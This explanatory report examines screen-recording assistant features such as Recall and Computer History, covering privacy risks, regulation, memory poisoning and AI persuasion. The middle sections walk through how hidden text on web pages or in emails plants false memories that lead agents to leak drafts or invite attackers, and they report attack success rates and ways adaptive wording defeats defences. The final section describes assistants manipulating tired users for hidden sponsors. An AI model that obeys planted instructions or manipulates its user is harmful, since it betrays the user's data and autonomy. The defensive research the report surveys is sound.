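A controlling partner can read the record with only the computer and its password or PIN. Recall accepts a PIN after setup, and OpenAI's memory files are readable once someone unlocks the Mac. Kaspersky estimates that a nosy relative could read through this record in five minutes. It advises people who live with an overly controlling family member to limit Computer History or turn it off. Sahib writes in *Brave blocks Microsoft Recall by default* that a lasting record of someone's browsing is especially open to abuse in cases of intimate partner violence.

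Making the feature opt-in protects people less from a partner than from a company, because the person who opts in may not be the person whose activity the software records. A partner with the Mac's password and a suitable ChatGPT plan could switch on Computer History and read the results each evening. The ChatGPT icon in the menu bar might reveal this, but it would look normal to someone who already used the app. Recall is harder to start secretly because its setup requires a face or fingerprint scan.

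Suppose a woman emails a friend about leaving her husband, then deletes the email and clears her browser history. Neither step removes a snapshot of the email or a summary of it. She could avoid this by writing in a private browser window, which both products are designed to ignore, but she would have to know that recording was on. She could also delete the entry afterwards, although a husband who checks the timeline every day might notice the gap.

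No such case seems to have become public, but abuse at home often goes unreported.

### The company and its next owner

Microsoft doesn't receive Recall's snapshots. OpenAI receives Computer History's events to summarise them, and promises not to keep them afterwards. A user who relies on such a promise also relies on the company's terms and ownership staying the same. Both changed in December 2025 for people who had bought recording products from Limitless.

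After Meta bought Limitless, customers in the EU, the UK, Brazil, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and China were among those who lost the service. TechInformed reports that they had until 19 December, two weeks after the announcement, to export their data. Where the service continued, owners of the Pendant microphone no longer had to pay a subscription, but they had to accept a new privacy policy and terms of service. Limitless assured customers that their data would "remain safe" whether or not they kept using the device, and gave them tools to export or delete the data.

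People who had trusted an independent start-up with their private conversations now had to decide whether to trust Meta as well, and in some countries they had two weeks to save their data. None of this is evidence that Meta misused anyone's recordings. Rewind's users had their recordings on their own Macs, so buying the company didn't give Meta those files, but the users still lost the program that made them.

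### Courts and police

Courts can generally order the parties to a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents, and police with a warrant can search a computer. A screen history could be useful in both cases because it may contain copies of things the user has deleted elsewhere. Recall's record would have to come from the user's computer, since Microsoft has no copy.

States might also seek Computer History data from OpenAI. Kaspersky notes that OpenAI promises not to keep the background sessions unless the law requires it. In 2025, a US court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times. That order came before OpenAI offered any screen history, but a court could make a similar one about the event files.

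Memory files would make poor evidence. Suppose someone leaks the proposal, a funder sues, and the court wants to know whether Priya had seen it. A memory file might record that the user discussed it with her on Slack, but the software inferred this, and nobody can check it once the events and the Slack messages are gone. A Recall snapshot of the conversation would be much better evidence, for or against the user.

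There seems to be no public case yet in which a court or police force has relied on Recall snapshots or OpenAI's memory files.

### People who never agreed

Whoever reads the record will also learn about the people the user deals with. In the BBC's *Microsoft rolls out AI screenshot tool dubbed 'privacy nightmare'* (2025), the privacy campaigner Kris Shrishak called Recall's opt-in an improvement but objected that Recall would still capture information about others "who cannot consent". Jake Hurfurt made the same objection in Big Brother Watch's *Metro* (2025).

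Both gave the example of disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Suppose Priya sets a message to vanish five minutes after the user reads it. If Recall takes a snapshot during those five minutes, the image outlasts the message. Newer computers delete snapshots after 90 days by default, so Shrishak exaggerated in saying Recall would store it "forever", but the image can still last much longer than Priya intended.

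The BBC pointed out that the recipient could always have taken a screenshot, and no app can stop someone determined to keep a message. But taking a screenshot requires a decision to keep that message. Recall would save it automatically, and a colleague whom Priya rightly trusts might have forgotten that Recall was on. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, helps explain the objection. It holds that information should flow only as the norms of its original setting allow. Keeping a copy violates the understanding that Priya's message would disappear, even if it contained no secrets.

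OpenAI makes the user responsible for this. Its documentation tells users to turn Computer History off while communicating with others unless they have those people's prior express consent, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe*. A user who followed this advice would have to ask Priya, Tom and everyone else who writes to them for consent, or pause recording many times a day.

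The advice also conflicts with how OpenAI promotes the feature. In the launch video, the assistant checked whether Kundel had shared a document with his colleagues on Slack. Requests like that would be harder to answer if the user had paused recording during every conversation. Most users will probably leave it running, and the people they write to won't know.

### How other developers blocked Recall

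In May 2025, Signal responded to Recall by blocking it from capturing Signal messages on Windows 11 by default. Signal's Windows app marks its window with a flag meant for films and other copy-protected video, so Windows leaves the window blank in every screenshot, including Recall's (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*).

The method is crude because it also blocks screenshots the user wants to take, and it can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers used by people with impaired sight. Users can turn the setting off after seeing a warning. Signal said it had no better choice because Microsoft had given app developers no way to block only Recall. It asked operating system makers to provide one, and warned that it would stop supporting any platform where it could no longer protect messages.

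The web browser Brave could block Recall more easily because Recall already ignores private browsing windows. From version 1.81, Brave identifies all its tabs to Windows as private. Ordinary screenshots still work, and users who want Recall can switch it back on. Sahib notes that Windows offers this option only to browsers, and joins Signal in asking Microsoft to extend it to other apps. The ad blocker AdGuard also began blocking Recall by default, according to Engadget's *Brave and AdGuard now block Microsoft Recall by default*.

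Microsoft doesn't seem to have met the request. In August 2026, Signal's help page *Screen Security* still described the block on all screenshots, which Signal would have little reason to keep if it could exclude Recall alone.

Signal's setting protects messages only on the computer where it is turned on. If Priya has it on and the user has turned it off, Recall can still save her messages from the user's screen. Signal introduced the setting only for Windows, so it doesn't block Computer History on a Mac. A Mac user has to add Signal to the list of excluded apps, as Kaspersky recommends for every app used for private conversations.

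### What regulators and the law require

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, contacted Microsoft within days of Recall's announcement in May 2024. In its first statement, the ICO (2024) said it expected companies to be open about how they use people's data and to process only what a specific purpose requires. Fortune (2024) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the EU, also asked the company for information.

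Microsoft made Recall opt-in the following month. That autumn, the ICO said Microsoft had told it about a "series of changes" and that it would keep assessing Recall, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Relaunches Controversial AI Snapshot Tool*. In April 2025, the ICO told the BBC that it had "continued to engage" with Microsoft, that it does not approve products in advance, and that it would act if companies failed to protect people's data. It doesn't seem to have announced a finding on Recall since then.

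European data-protection law probably doesn't protect Priya when a friend runs Recall at home, because it exempts what people do for purely personal or household purposes. The exemption doesn't cover a company that processes the data itself, as OpenAI does when it summarises events, or an employer whose staff record their work. An employer in Europe would need a legal basis for the recording and have to tell staff about it. European regulators generally doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. According to RTÉ's analysis, workers can resist by using their legal rights together, even though the employer has more power.

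Laws on recording conversations vary too. US federal law lets people record a call they take part in, while California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree. These rules matter most for products that record voices, such as Screenpipe and the Pendant. It is less clear how they apply to the live captions that Computer History can log during a video call.

Europeans got most of these products later than other users. Recall came out in April 2025 and reached the EU in July, as ITdaily's *Windows Recall available for European users* reported. OpenAI launched Chronicle outside the EU, the UK and Switzerland in April 2026, extended it to them in June, and retired it two months later. Computer History has been available there since 20 August 2026, a week after its launch.

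OpenAI gives no reason in its release notes for holding Computer History back. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* links stricter privacy requirements to OpenAI's separate decision to leave Codex's memories off by default in Europe. Those requirements may also help explain why Chronicle and Computer History came late, but the link to the memories decision is the site's own interpretation.

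### How much of this was already visible?

People who aren't worried about screen histories can argue that computers already hold most of this information. Browsers list the pages people visit, email providers keep their messages, and many employers monitor work accounts. The BBC's *Microsoft 'recalls' screenshot feature after outcry* notes that many devices could search a user's files, emails and browsing history before Recall added screenshots.

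The reply is most convincing for employers. A company that runs its staff's email, chat and document storage could already reconstruct most of the morning's work on the funding proposal, and Meta recorded its employees without using Recall or Computer History. The reply is less convincing for a jealous partner. Without memory files, the partner would have to open one app after another and interpret what was there without being caught. With them, the software has already collected and summarized most of that information.

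A single record also shows how a person's activity in different services is connected. An investigator might get the chat with Priya from Slack and the proposal's editing history from another company, but neither would show that the user read a message from Tom just before changing the budget. The record also contains things that exist nowhere else, such as an angry reply that the user typed and then deleted.

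Storing the record on the user's own computer protects it from some watchers, such as Microsoft, but not from others, such as a partner who lives in the same house. An expert quoted by GZERO Media (2024) said that local storage reduces some surveillance risks, but that the software still monitors people in great detail. She accepted that collecting data was not new, but worried that doing so on a larger scale would create new opportunities for misuse.

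Summaries can also make a watcher more confident than the evidence justifies. A manager who saw three visits to a jobs site in a browser history could interpret them in several ways. If the assistant summarized the same visits in a memory file as "User is looking for a new job", the manager might accept that as fact without asking the employee.

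## Can something shown on a screen corrupt an assistant's memory?

Something shown on a screen can probably corrupt an assistant's memory. Researchers have repeatedly planted false or hostile statements in the memories of AI agents through documents, emails and other material the agents read, and the agents have acted on them in later sessions. None of the studies described here used a screen history, but OpenAI warns that its screen-recording features increase the risk.

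The underlying weakness is prompt injection, in which an AI system reads text and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Usually the effect ends with the conversation. But if the system saves the text, or a statement based on it, in long-term memory, the effect can return weeks later. This is called memory poisoning, a term that also covers false statements that contain no instruction, such as a wrong email address for a colleague.

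### Six links

Suppose the person with the funding proposal opens a web page of advice on grants. Someone has added a line claiming that the reader always sends drafts to a certain outside address for checking. Six things have to happen before this does any harm:

1. The page appears on the user's screen.
2. The screen-history software captures the line.
3. A model summarises the captured material and keeps the claim.
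4. The software stores the summary in a memory file.
5. The assistant retrieves that file in a later session.
6. The assistant acts on it and sends the draft to the attacker.

Any of these steps may fail. The user may have excluded the site from recording, or the browser may not pass that part of the page to the accessibility interface. The model may recognise the line as an attack, or leave it out because it has ten minutes of activity to summarise. The user may read the memory file and delete the claim. A later question about football results shouldn't retrieve a note about drafts, and even if the assistant does retrieve the note, it may ignore it or check with the user first.

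The chance of the whole attack succeeding is the product of the chances at each link. Here is an example with invented numbers, which starts after the software has captured the line and treats summarising and storing as one link. Suppose 50% of assistants store the claim, 60% of those retrieve it in a later session, and 70% of those act on it:

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.21, or 21%

Out of 100 assistants, 50 store the claim, 30 of those 50 (60%) retrieve it, and 21 of those 30 (70%) send the draft. A defence at one step can therefore make the whole attack less likely to succeed. If only 5% stored the claim and the other rates stayed the same, about 2% would send the draft.

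However, the 21% covers only one later session, and the false memory remains afterward. If the user asks for help with drafts in five sessions, and each has an independent 42% chance (0.60 × 0.70) of going wrong, about 93% of the assistants that stored the claim will act on it at least once. That raises the overall share from 21% to about 47%, close to the share that stored the claim.

### What continuous capture changes

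Attacks on ChatGPT's memory predate its screen histories. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described three routes for such attacks on his blog: connected apps, uploaded documents or images, and web browsing (Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*). Al-Sibai's *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds* reports that one Word document planted false memories that he was more than 100 years old and lived in the Matrix. OpenAI closed his first report as a "Model Safety Issue". After he showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT keep sending a user's conversations to an outside server, the company blocked the sending, but a hostile document could still plant the memory.

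A year later, the security company Tenable found that hidden instructions on a web page could also corrupt ChatGPT's memory (*Researchers Find ChatGPT Vulnerabilities That Let Attackers Trick AI Into Leaking Data*, The Hacker News, 2025). This was one of seven techniques Tenable found, and OpenAI has fixed some of the flaws involved.

In Tenable's attack, the user had to ask ChatGPT to summarise the page, but with continuous capture the user only has to open it. OpenAI's documentation for Chronicle warned that if a user browsed a site containing malicious instructions for agents, "Codex may follow those instructions." Help Net Security reports that OpenAI gives nearly the same warning for Computer History. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* notes that the warning also covers malicious content in apps. A stranger who can email the user may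 be able to get text into the record.

A model could follow such an instruction either in the hidden session that writes the memory file or in a later chat that loads the file. That chat can also include recent interaction events, so the page's original wording might reach the assistant without being summarized first.

A summary can also leave out where a claim came from and who wrote it. For example, "A web page claims that its readers send drafts to this address" may become "User sends drafts to this address for checking", which reads like the user's own habit. GUM made a similar mistake when it took a phishing email as evidence of its user's interests.

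Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of memory corruption to two weaknesses in current agents in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. When text from several sources sits in the same context, a model can't reliably tell which source a statement came from. And the prompts for condensing a history typically don't require models to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The list of apps at the top of a Computer History file helps a little, but the assistant can't tell from it which app a particular sentence came from.

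A malicious program on the same computer could presumably skip most of the chain by adding a line to one of OpenAI's unencrypted memory files. Recall is less exposed, because it doesn't write memory files or act on what it has saved. Its snapshots could still contain the hostile line, which would matter if the user let another company's assistant read them.

### What the 2026 studies tested

Five studies from 2026 followed hostile text from an agent's input to its later behaviour. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) named the attack "sleeper memory poisoning" because the planted statement does nothing until a relevant request arrives. They hid hostile text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and computer code, and tested six models on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory.

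Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases that check first whether an agent writes a hostile statement to memory and then whether it affects a later session. The hostile text arrived in documents, web pages, emails, files and software tool output. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. The email and web page tests were less realistic because the researchers pasted in the text as a block labelled as outside data instead of letting the agent fetch it.

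In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) attacked OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, which they ran with DeepSeek and Qwen models instead of Anthropic's own. They put a hostile rule in the middle of a quiz question and saved the question as a text file, PDF or image. The user asked the agent to answer the question, then started a new session and asked for something ordinary, like creating a calendar event. The researchers checked whether the agent also invited the attacker.

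*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) used email to corrupt an agent's memory. In one scenario, a message claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed hostile text in a tool's output and compared five memory systems over 155 long sequences of tasks.

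None of these studies used screens captured in the background. Huang and colleagues' images look most like snapshots, but the user gave them to the agent with a question. The email study is closer to background capture in another way, because its agents monitor the inbox without the user having to hand anything over.

The studies define success differently, so the table is a guide to the size of the problem and not a ranking.

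| Study | What carried the hostile text | Tested on | Stored it | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Documents | Six models | 5.5–99.8% | 42–89% of related requests, after retrieval |
| Dash and colleagues | Documents, web pages, emails, files, tool output | OpenClaw / HERMES | 34% / 67% | 17% / 65% of stored cases |
| Huang and colleagues | Text, PDF and image files | OpenClaw / Claude Code | 74% / 67% | 56% / 82% of later sessions |
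| Torres and colleagues | Emails | Five agents | About 98% | About 60% |
| Yang and colleagues | Tool output | Five memory systems | 61–99% | 8–21% of all later tasks |

Multiplying the averages for MPBench gives a rough overall rate of 6% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, although both agents used the same model. HERMES saves things more readily and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it runs a search. Dash and colleagues conclude that the habits that make an agent better at long tasks also make its memory easier to poison.

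### Getting into memory

The storage rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report vary widely, mostly because of differences between models and between kinds of false memory. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false statements about a user's preferences or beliefs and 91.5% of those meant to change what an agent does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the statements about preferences or beliefs and only 6.5% of those meant to change what an agent does.

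These rates apply when the assistant writes its own memories. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5% when a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save, a setup more like Computer History's hidden summarising session. GPT-5.5 also stored less when the researchers changed the software around it to present documents and memories the way Claude or Gemini does.

The high rates depended on well-chosen wording. The researchers used one AI model to generate versions of the hostile text and another to analyze why they had failed, until a single template worked across many documents. A simpler attack disguised as a user review succeeded less than 5% of the time with GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 79% of the false preferences even from this attack.

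Wording that sounds like the user can also help a hostile rule get into memory. On Claude Code, Huang and colleagues' rule got in 83% of the time when they wrote it in the first person, as if the user were asking, and 48% of the time when they wrote it impersonally. On OpenClaw, the style made almost no difference.

Repetition may be a bigger problem for screen histories. In one class of MPBench attack, the same claim appears several times in what the agent reads, and the model that condenses the history treats the repetition as a sign of importance. These attacks succeeded in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES. A hostile page left open all morning could produce this repetition without any extra effort by the attacker.

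Images were less effective than text. Averaged over the models, OpenClaw stored the hostile rule from 99% of text files but 55% of images, and Claude Code stored it from 91% of text files and 48% of images. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent needs an extra step to read an image and is more likely to treat the result as untrusted. Computer History, which captures text directly, might therefore be easier to attack than a system that relies on screenshots. But Chronicle's model also received OCR text, so the difference in vulnerability between OpenAI's two designs could be small.

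### Coming back out

Memory software usually retrieves a planted memory only when the user asks about something related. In Pulipaka and colleagues' main test, the software retrieved it for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. An attacker who wants the funding proposal would therefore write a claim about drafts. The researchers also reworded their false memories to resemble questions a user might ask, which makes software that searches by similarity more likely to retrieve them.

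A crowded memory gives some protection. Yang and colleagues loaded each memory system with about 48 ordinary conversations before the attack. The systems stored the hostile text about as often as before, but retrieved it much less. Letta, which had acted on the text more than any other system in some earlier tests, never acted on it in this one. Computer History can write 48 files in a single working day, so it would hold far more ordinary text alongside any false line. The protection is weaker if the attacker knows what the user is likely to ask.

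Even low rates can add up over many tasks, as in the invented example with five sessions. Real measurements show the same effect. After the same 48 conversations, the agent using the system called Memora carried out the attacker's goal in only 5% of later tasks. But each sequence contained many tasks, and the agent carried out the goal at least once in 45% of the sequences.

The hostile text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a planted memory may save a record of what it did. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. A screen history might make this worse. If the assistant sends a draft to the attacker's address, the software could record this as the user's own activity, and the next summary would contain what looks like independent evidence that the user sends drafts there.

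The user may not notice when the attack begins. On Claude Code with Qwen3-Max, the hostile rule caused a leak in 6% of original sessions but in 70% of the later sessions that tested it. The rule also survives some ordinary use. After five unrelated tasks with a DeepSeek model, Claude Code still invited the attacker to 93% of calendar events, down from 97%, while OpenClaw's leaks through email fell from 37% to 10%.

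Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated how often the whole attack succeeds on related requests. Across models, the success rate ranged from 41% to 74% for false preferences and from 3% to 66% for memories meant to change an agent's actions. Multiplying the rates they measured for each step doesn't always give these totals. For GPT-5.4, the rates for memories meant to change an agent's actions multiply to 79% (97% × 98% × 83%), which is higher than any total they report. They measured the later steps separately, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored too few false memories for a fair test. Multiplying the average rates could overestimate the total because the memories that are easiest to plant may not be the ones an agent is most likely to act on.

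Yang and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They had picked these from attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that the problem exists in real products but not how often attacks would succeed. Memories planted for commercial manipulation were among the easiest to plant, and they cite a Microsoft report from February 2026 on people manipulating AI memory for profit.

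### Screening what goes in

The simplest defence is to tell the assistant not to form memories from outside material. With GPT-5.5, a plain instruction only reduced the rate at which it stored false preferences from 99.8% to 94.6%. A more elaborate instruction, which Pulipaka and colleagues improved automatically over many attempts, reduced it to 1.2%. But when the attacker knew the format of the defence and adapted to it, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi-K2.6. The same defence stopped every attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

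Another approach is to scan the text before the assistant reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks that contained a recognisable command, but only 43% of those worded as ordinary facts or past experiences. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a scanner that was much better at locating hostile passages, but they tested it on their own attack, which uses instructions.

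If the attack is just a false statement, there may be nothing to detect. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, a memory system made by the author's company. An AI model wrote 360 short, ordinary-looking exchanges containing wrong facts, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. Aegis screens everything it stores and had caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in another test, but it refused none of these exchanges.

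The false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory, yet the share of questions an assistant answered correctly from it fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that no filter that looks only at the text could have prevented this, because detecting the false exchanges required knowing how many playlists the user had. The filter on a screen history would have the same problem with "Priya's new address is...". It could compare the claim with Priya's earlier messages, but then it would be checking facts as well as wording.

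### Ranking by source

Memory software can also check memories when it retrieves them. Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, combines rules about what the agent may save with an optional filter that reads each retrieved memory and removes any that contain hidden instructions. They report that it greatly reduces successful attacks while making the agent only slightly less useful. Filtering at retrieval can also catch statements planted before anyone installed the defence.

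Aegis uses provenance instead. It gives each memory a trust value according to how it arrived, 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from untrusted sources, and adds this to a measure of how closely the memory matches the question. Leaving out some smaller terms, such as age:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

Here *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are the weights for similarity and trust, set by default to 0.60 and 0.15. With these weights, a trusted memory ranks above an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity is less than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false exchanges reused the words of the questions and led by 0.32, so the defence made no detectable difference. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised this limit to 0.544, and accuracy recovered from 30% to 47.5%.

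The stronger setting has a serious drawback. The similarities in this table are invented, except for the false claim's lead of 0.32, which comes from the study.

| Stored statement | Similarity | Trust | Score as shipped | Score with more weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement by the user | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False claim from a web page | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Priya's message with the deadline | 0.90 | 0 | 0.540 | 0.405 |
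| Loosely related note by the user | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.345 | 0.425 |

With more weight on trust, the true statement ranks above the false one, but the loosely related note also ranks above Priya's message, which contains the answer. Karunanidhi tested this case by labelling the true answers as untrusted and leaving out the attack. Accuracy fell from 86% to 4% because the system retrieved none of the memories it needed.

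This would be a particular problem for a screen history, because other people wrote much of what it contains. An assistant that ignored everything from outside would be safe from the hostile web page but couldn't find Priya's deadline. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved material may come from untrusted sources, so that it's still included but can't crowd out the rest. Nobody has tested this in Aegis yet.

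Any such ranking also needs correct labels. Karunanidhi discusses another researcher, Louck, who argues that an attacker can "launder" a claim through the agent's own summary, because the software may treat the summary as more reliable than the page it came from. In Computer History, an AI model writes every memory file, so a label that recorded only the writer would be useless. The software would have to label each statement with its original app or website when it captured the text, and keep that label through every later summary. This seems feasible because an event log already contains app and site names, although it would be harder for a sentence that combines several sources.

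### Asking before acting

The last chance to stop the attack is to have the user confirm consequential actions, such as sending a file. Huang and colleagues added a reminder to each user request that told the agent to get explicit confirmation before saving rules from outside sources and before using stored rules in ways that might disclose information. In the calendar test, the reminder reduced how often Claude Code stored the hostile rule from 66% to 2% when the rule was in an image, but only from 97% to 84% when it was in a text file. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder had almost no effect. Claude Code invited the attacker 97% of the time with or without it, and OpenClaw's rate fell only from 98% to 97%.

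But this was only a request, and nothing forced the model to follow it. A program that blocks every outgoing message until the user clicks a button doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so these results aren't evidence against it. OpenAI says its agents are designed to check with the user before sensitive actions. It also advises people to give specific instructions, because broad ones make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

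That advice fits poorly with a screen history, which is supposed to let people make vague requests. If someone asks the assistant to "send the draft to whoever I was discussing it with", the assistant has to identify the recipient from memory, and a false memory could lead it to the wrong person. A confirmation box helps only if it shows the detail that the attacker changed. If it reads "Send the proposal to Priya?", the user will probably click yes, even if the address listed under her name belongs to someone else.

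## Could an assistant use the record to manipulate its user?

An assistant could use a screen history to manipulate its user even if no outsider has planted false memories. The record contains evidence of what the user cares about, when they are tired and how they like to think of themselves. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI system can use months of someone's screen history to change their mind. Researchers have mostly tested short profiles, which seem to make AI only slightly more persuasive.

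### Persuasion and manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Here it means influencing someone by exploiting a weakness in their judgement, or by hiding something that would change their response, instead of giving them reasons they can weigh.

Suppose the person with the funding proposal has made a mistake in the budget. At four in the afternoon, the assistant points it out, adds that the deadline is tomorrow, and suggests fixing it before dinner. The assistant has used the record to change what the person does, but they can check both reasons and refuse. Now suppose the assistant waits until eleven at night, when the person has tried and failed three times to fix the budget. It remarks that they often struggle with budgets and offers a template from a company that secretly pays the assistant's maker. Every word might be true, but the offer works because the person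 is exhausted and doesn't know about the payment.

One rough test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the assistant explained it. A reminder about a deadline still works if the assistant says it brought it up because the deadline is tomorrow. But if the assistant admitted that it had waited until the user was tired to suggest a purchase, the user probably wouldn't buy. The test isn't perfect, since people also fall for sales tricks they know well.

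A screen history could help an assistant manipulate its user in three ways. The assistant could fit its argument to the user's traits, choose a moment when they are stressed or tired, or change how they see themselves by telling them what they "really" want.

### Fitting the argument to the person

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

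When GPT-4 had these six facts, its odds of moving a participant towards its side were 81% higher than those of a human opponent without the facts. When GPT-4 didn't have them, its odds were 22% higher than the human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their value. The facts raised its odds by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues changed the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 and accepted that the comparison doesn't establish a benefit from personalisation.

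A much larger study could measure smaller effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 adults in the UK discuss political issues with 19 AI models. They tried three kinds of personalisation:

- giving the model the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it
- training the model on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party
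- using a second model, trained on the same information, to choose the most persuasive reply

Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalisation method added more than one point. By comparison, an instruction to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added another 2.3.

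The methods that made the models much more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone who wanted to mislead voters would therefore probably gain more from a model that makes many doubtful claims than from a file on each voter.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) looked for side effects of personalisation in ordinary advice. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and neither for the third. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, at about the same rate.

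On the last day, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the third group. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so they need to be replicated.

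After the first session, people in the personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know the user may feel intrusive. But they note that its different instructions may explain the result, since the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day.

### Choosing the moment

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could use signs of a person's state during a conversation. Each of 24 people wore a virtual reality headset for four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

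Before participants knew about the signals, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had them and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with the signals and 26% of those without. After the researchers told participants about the signals, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear change in how far their opinions moved. The researchers always told them halfway through, so the effect of telling them can't be separated from the effect of the order. One participant who knew about the signals by then still "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with them.

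These effects are large, but the study was small, and the chatbot that received the signals also received extra instructions. It asked fewer questions too, so a more assertive style might account for some of the difference. In an earlier test, judges rarely saw any adaptation to emotion when the model had the instructions but not the data. This suggests that the data changed the replies, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot was more persuasive because it read people correctly. Testing the chatbot with someone else's heart rate would help settle that.

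A screen history contains possible signs of tiredness and frustration, such as late hours, repeated use of "undo", and angry messages that the user typed and deleted, though it doesn't include heart rate. Models may interpret these signs badly, since they rarely recognised frustration in the GUIDE benchmark. But an assistant could exploit tiredness without recognising it, just by learning that the user accepts more offers after ten at night.

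### Why the results differ

| Study | What the AI had | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without them | 49% higher odds of greater agreement, possibly chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Models without them | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Earlier conversations or a survey profile | A chatbot with neither | None in closeness or in accepting impossible suggestions |
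| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | GPT-4 Turbo without them | 0.57 points of extra movement on a 7-point scale |

The two political studies don't really contradict each other. Salvi and colleagues' 81% figure comes from comparing a personalised AI with a human, and their estimate for personalisation alone is imprecise enough to be consistent with a very small effect. A chatbot can also learn a lot about someone by talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted seven turns on average, long enough for many people to explain their opinions to a model that started with no information about them.

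The kind of information used to tailor a message may also affect how persuasive it is. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument that demographic facts are too crude and that tailoring needs richer traits, such as personality or moral values. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a supporting 2024 study, in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. An assistant can also personalise either its manner or its content. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) varies these separately. In some groups the AI matches its tone and reply length to the user's personality, and in others it chooses what to emphasise based on the user's background and values.

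Tailoring can backfire when the assistant is wrong about the user. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. Participants judged about a quarter of GUM's propositions false, so an assistant that relied on them would sometimes misjudge the user in this way.

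None of the four studies in the table gave the model a long record of behaviour. The closest work uses people's past online posts. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which AI replies to hostile Reddit users drew on their posting history. Raters thought these replies were more likely than generic ones to bring the users back to civil discussion, but the ratings don't measure whether the users' behaviour changed.

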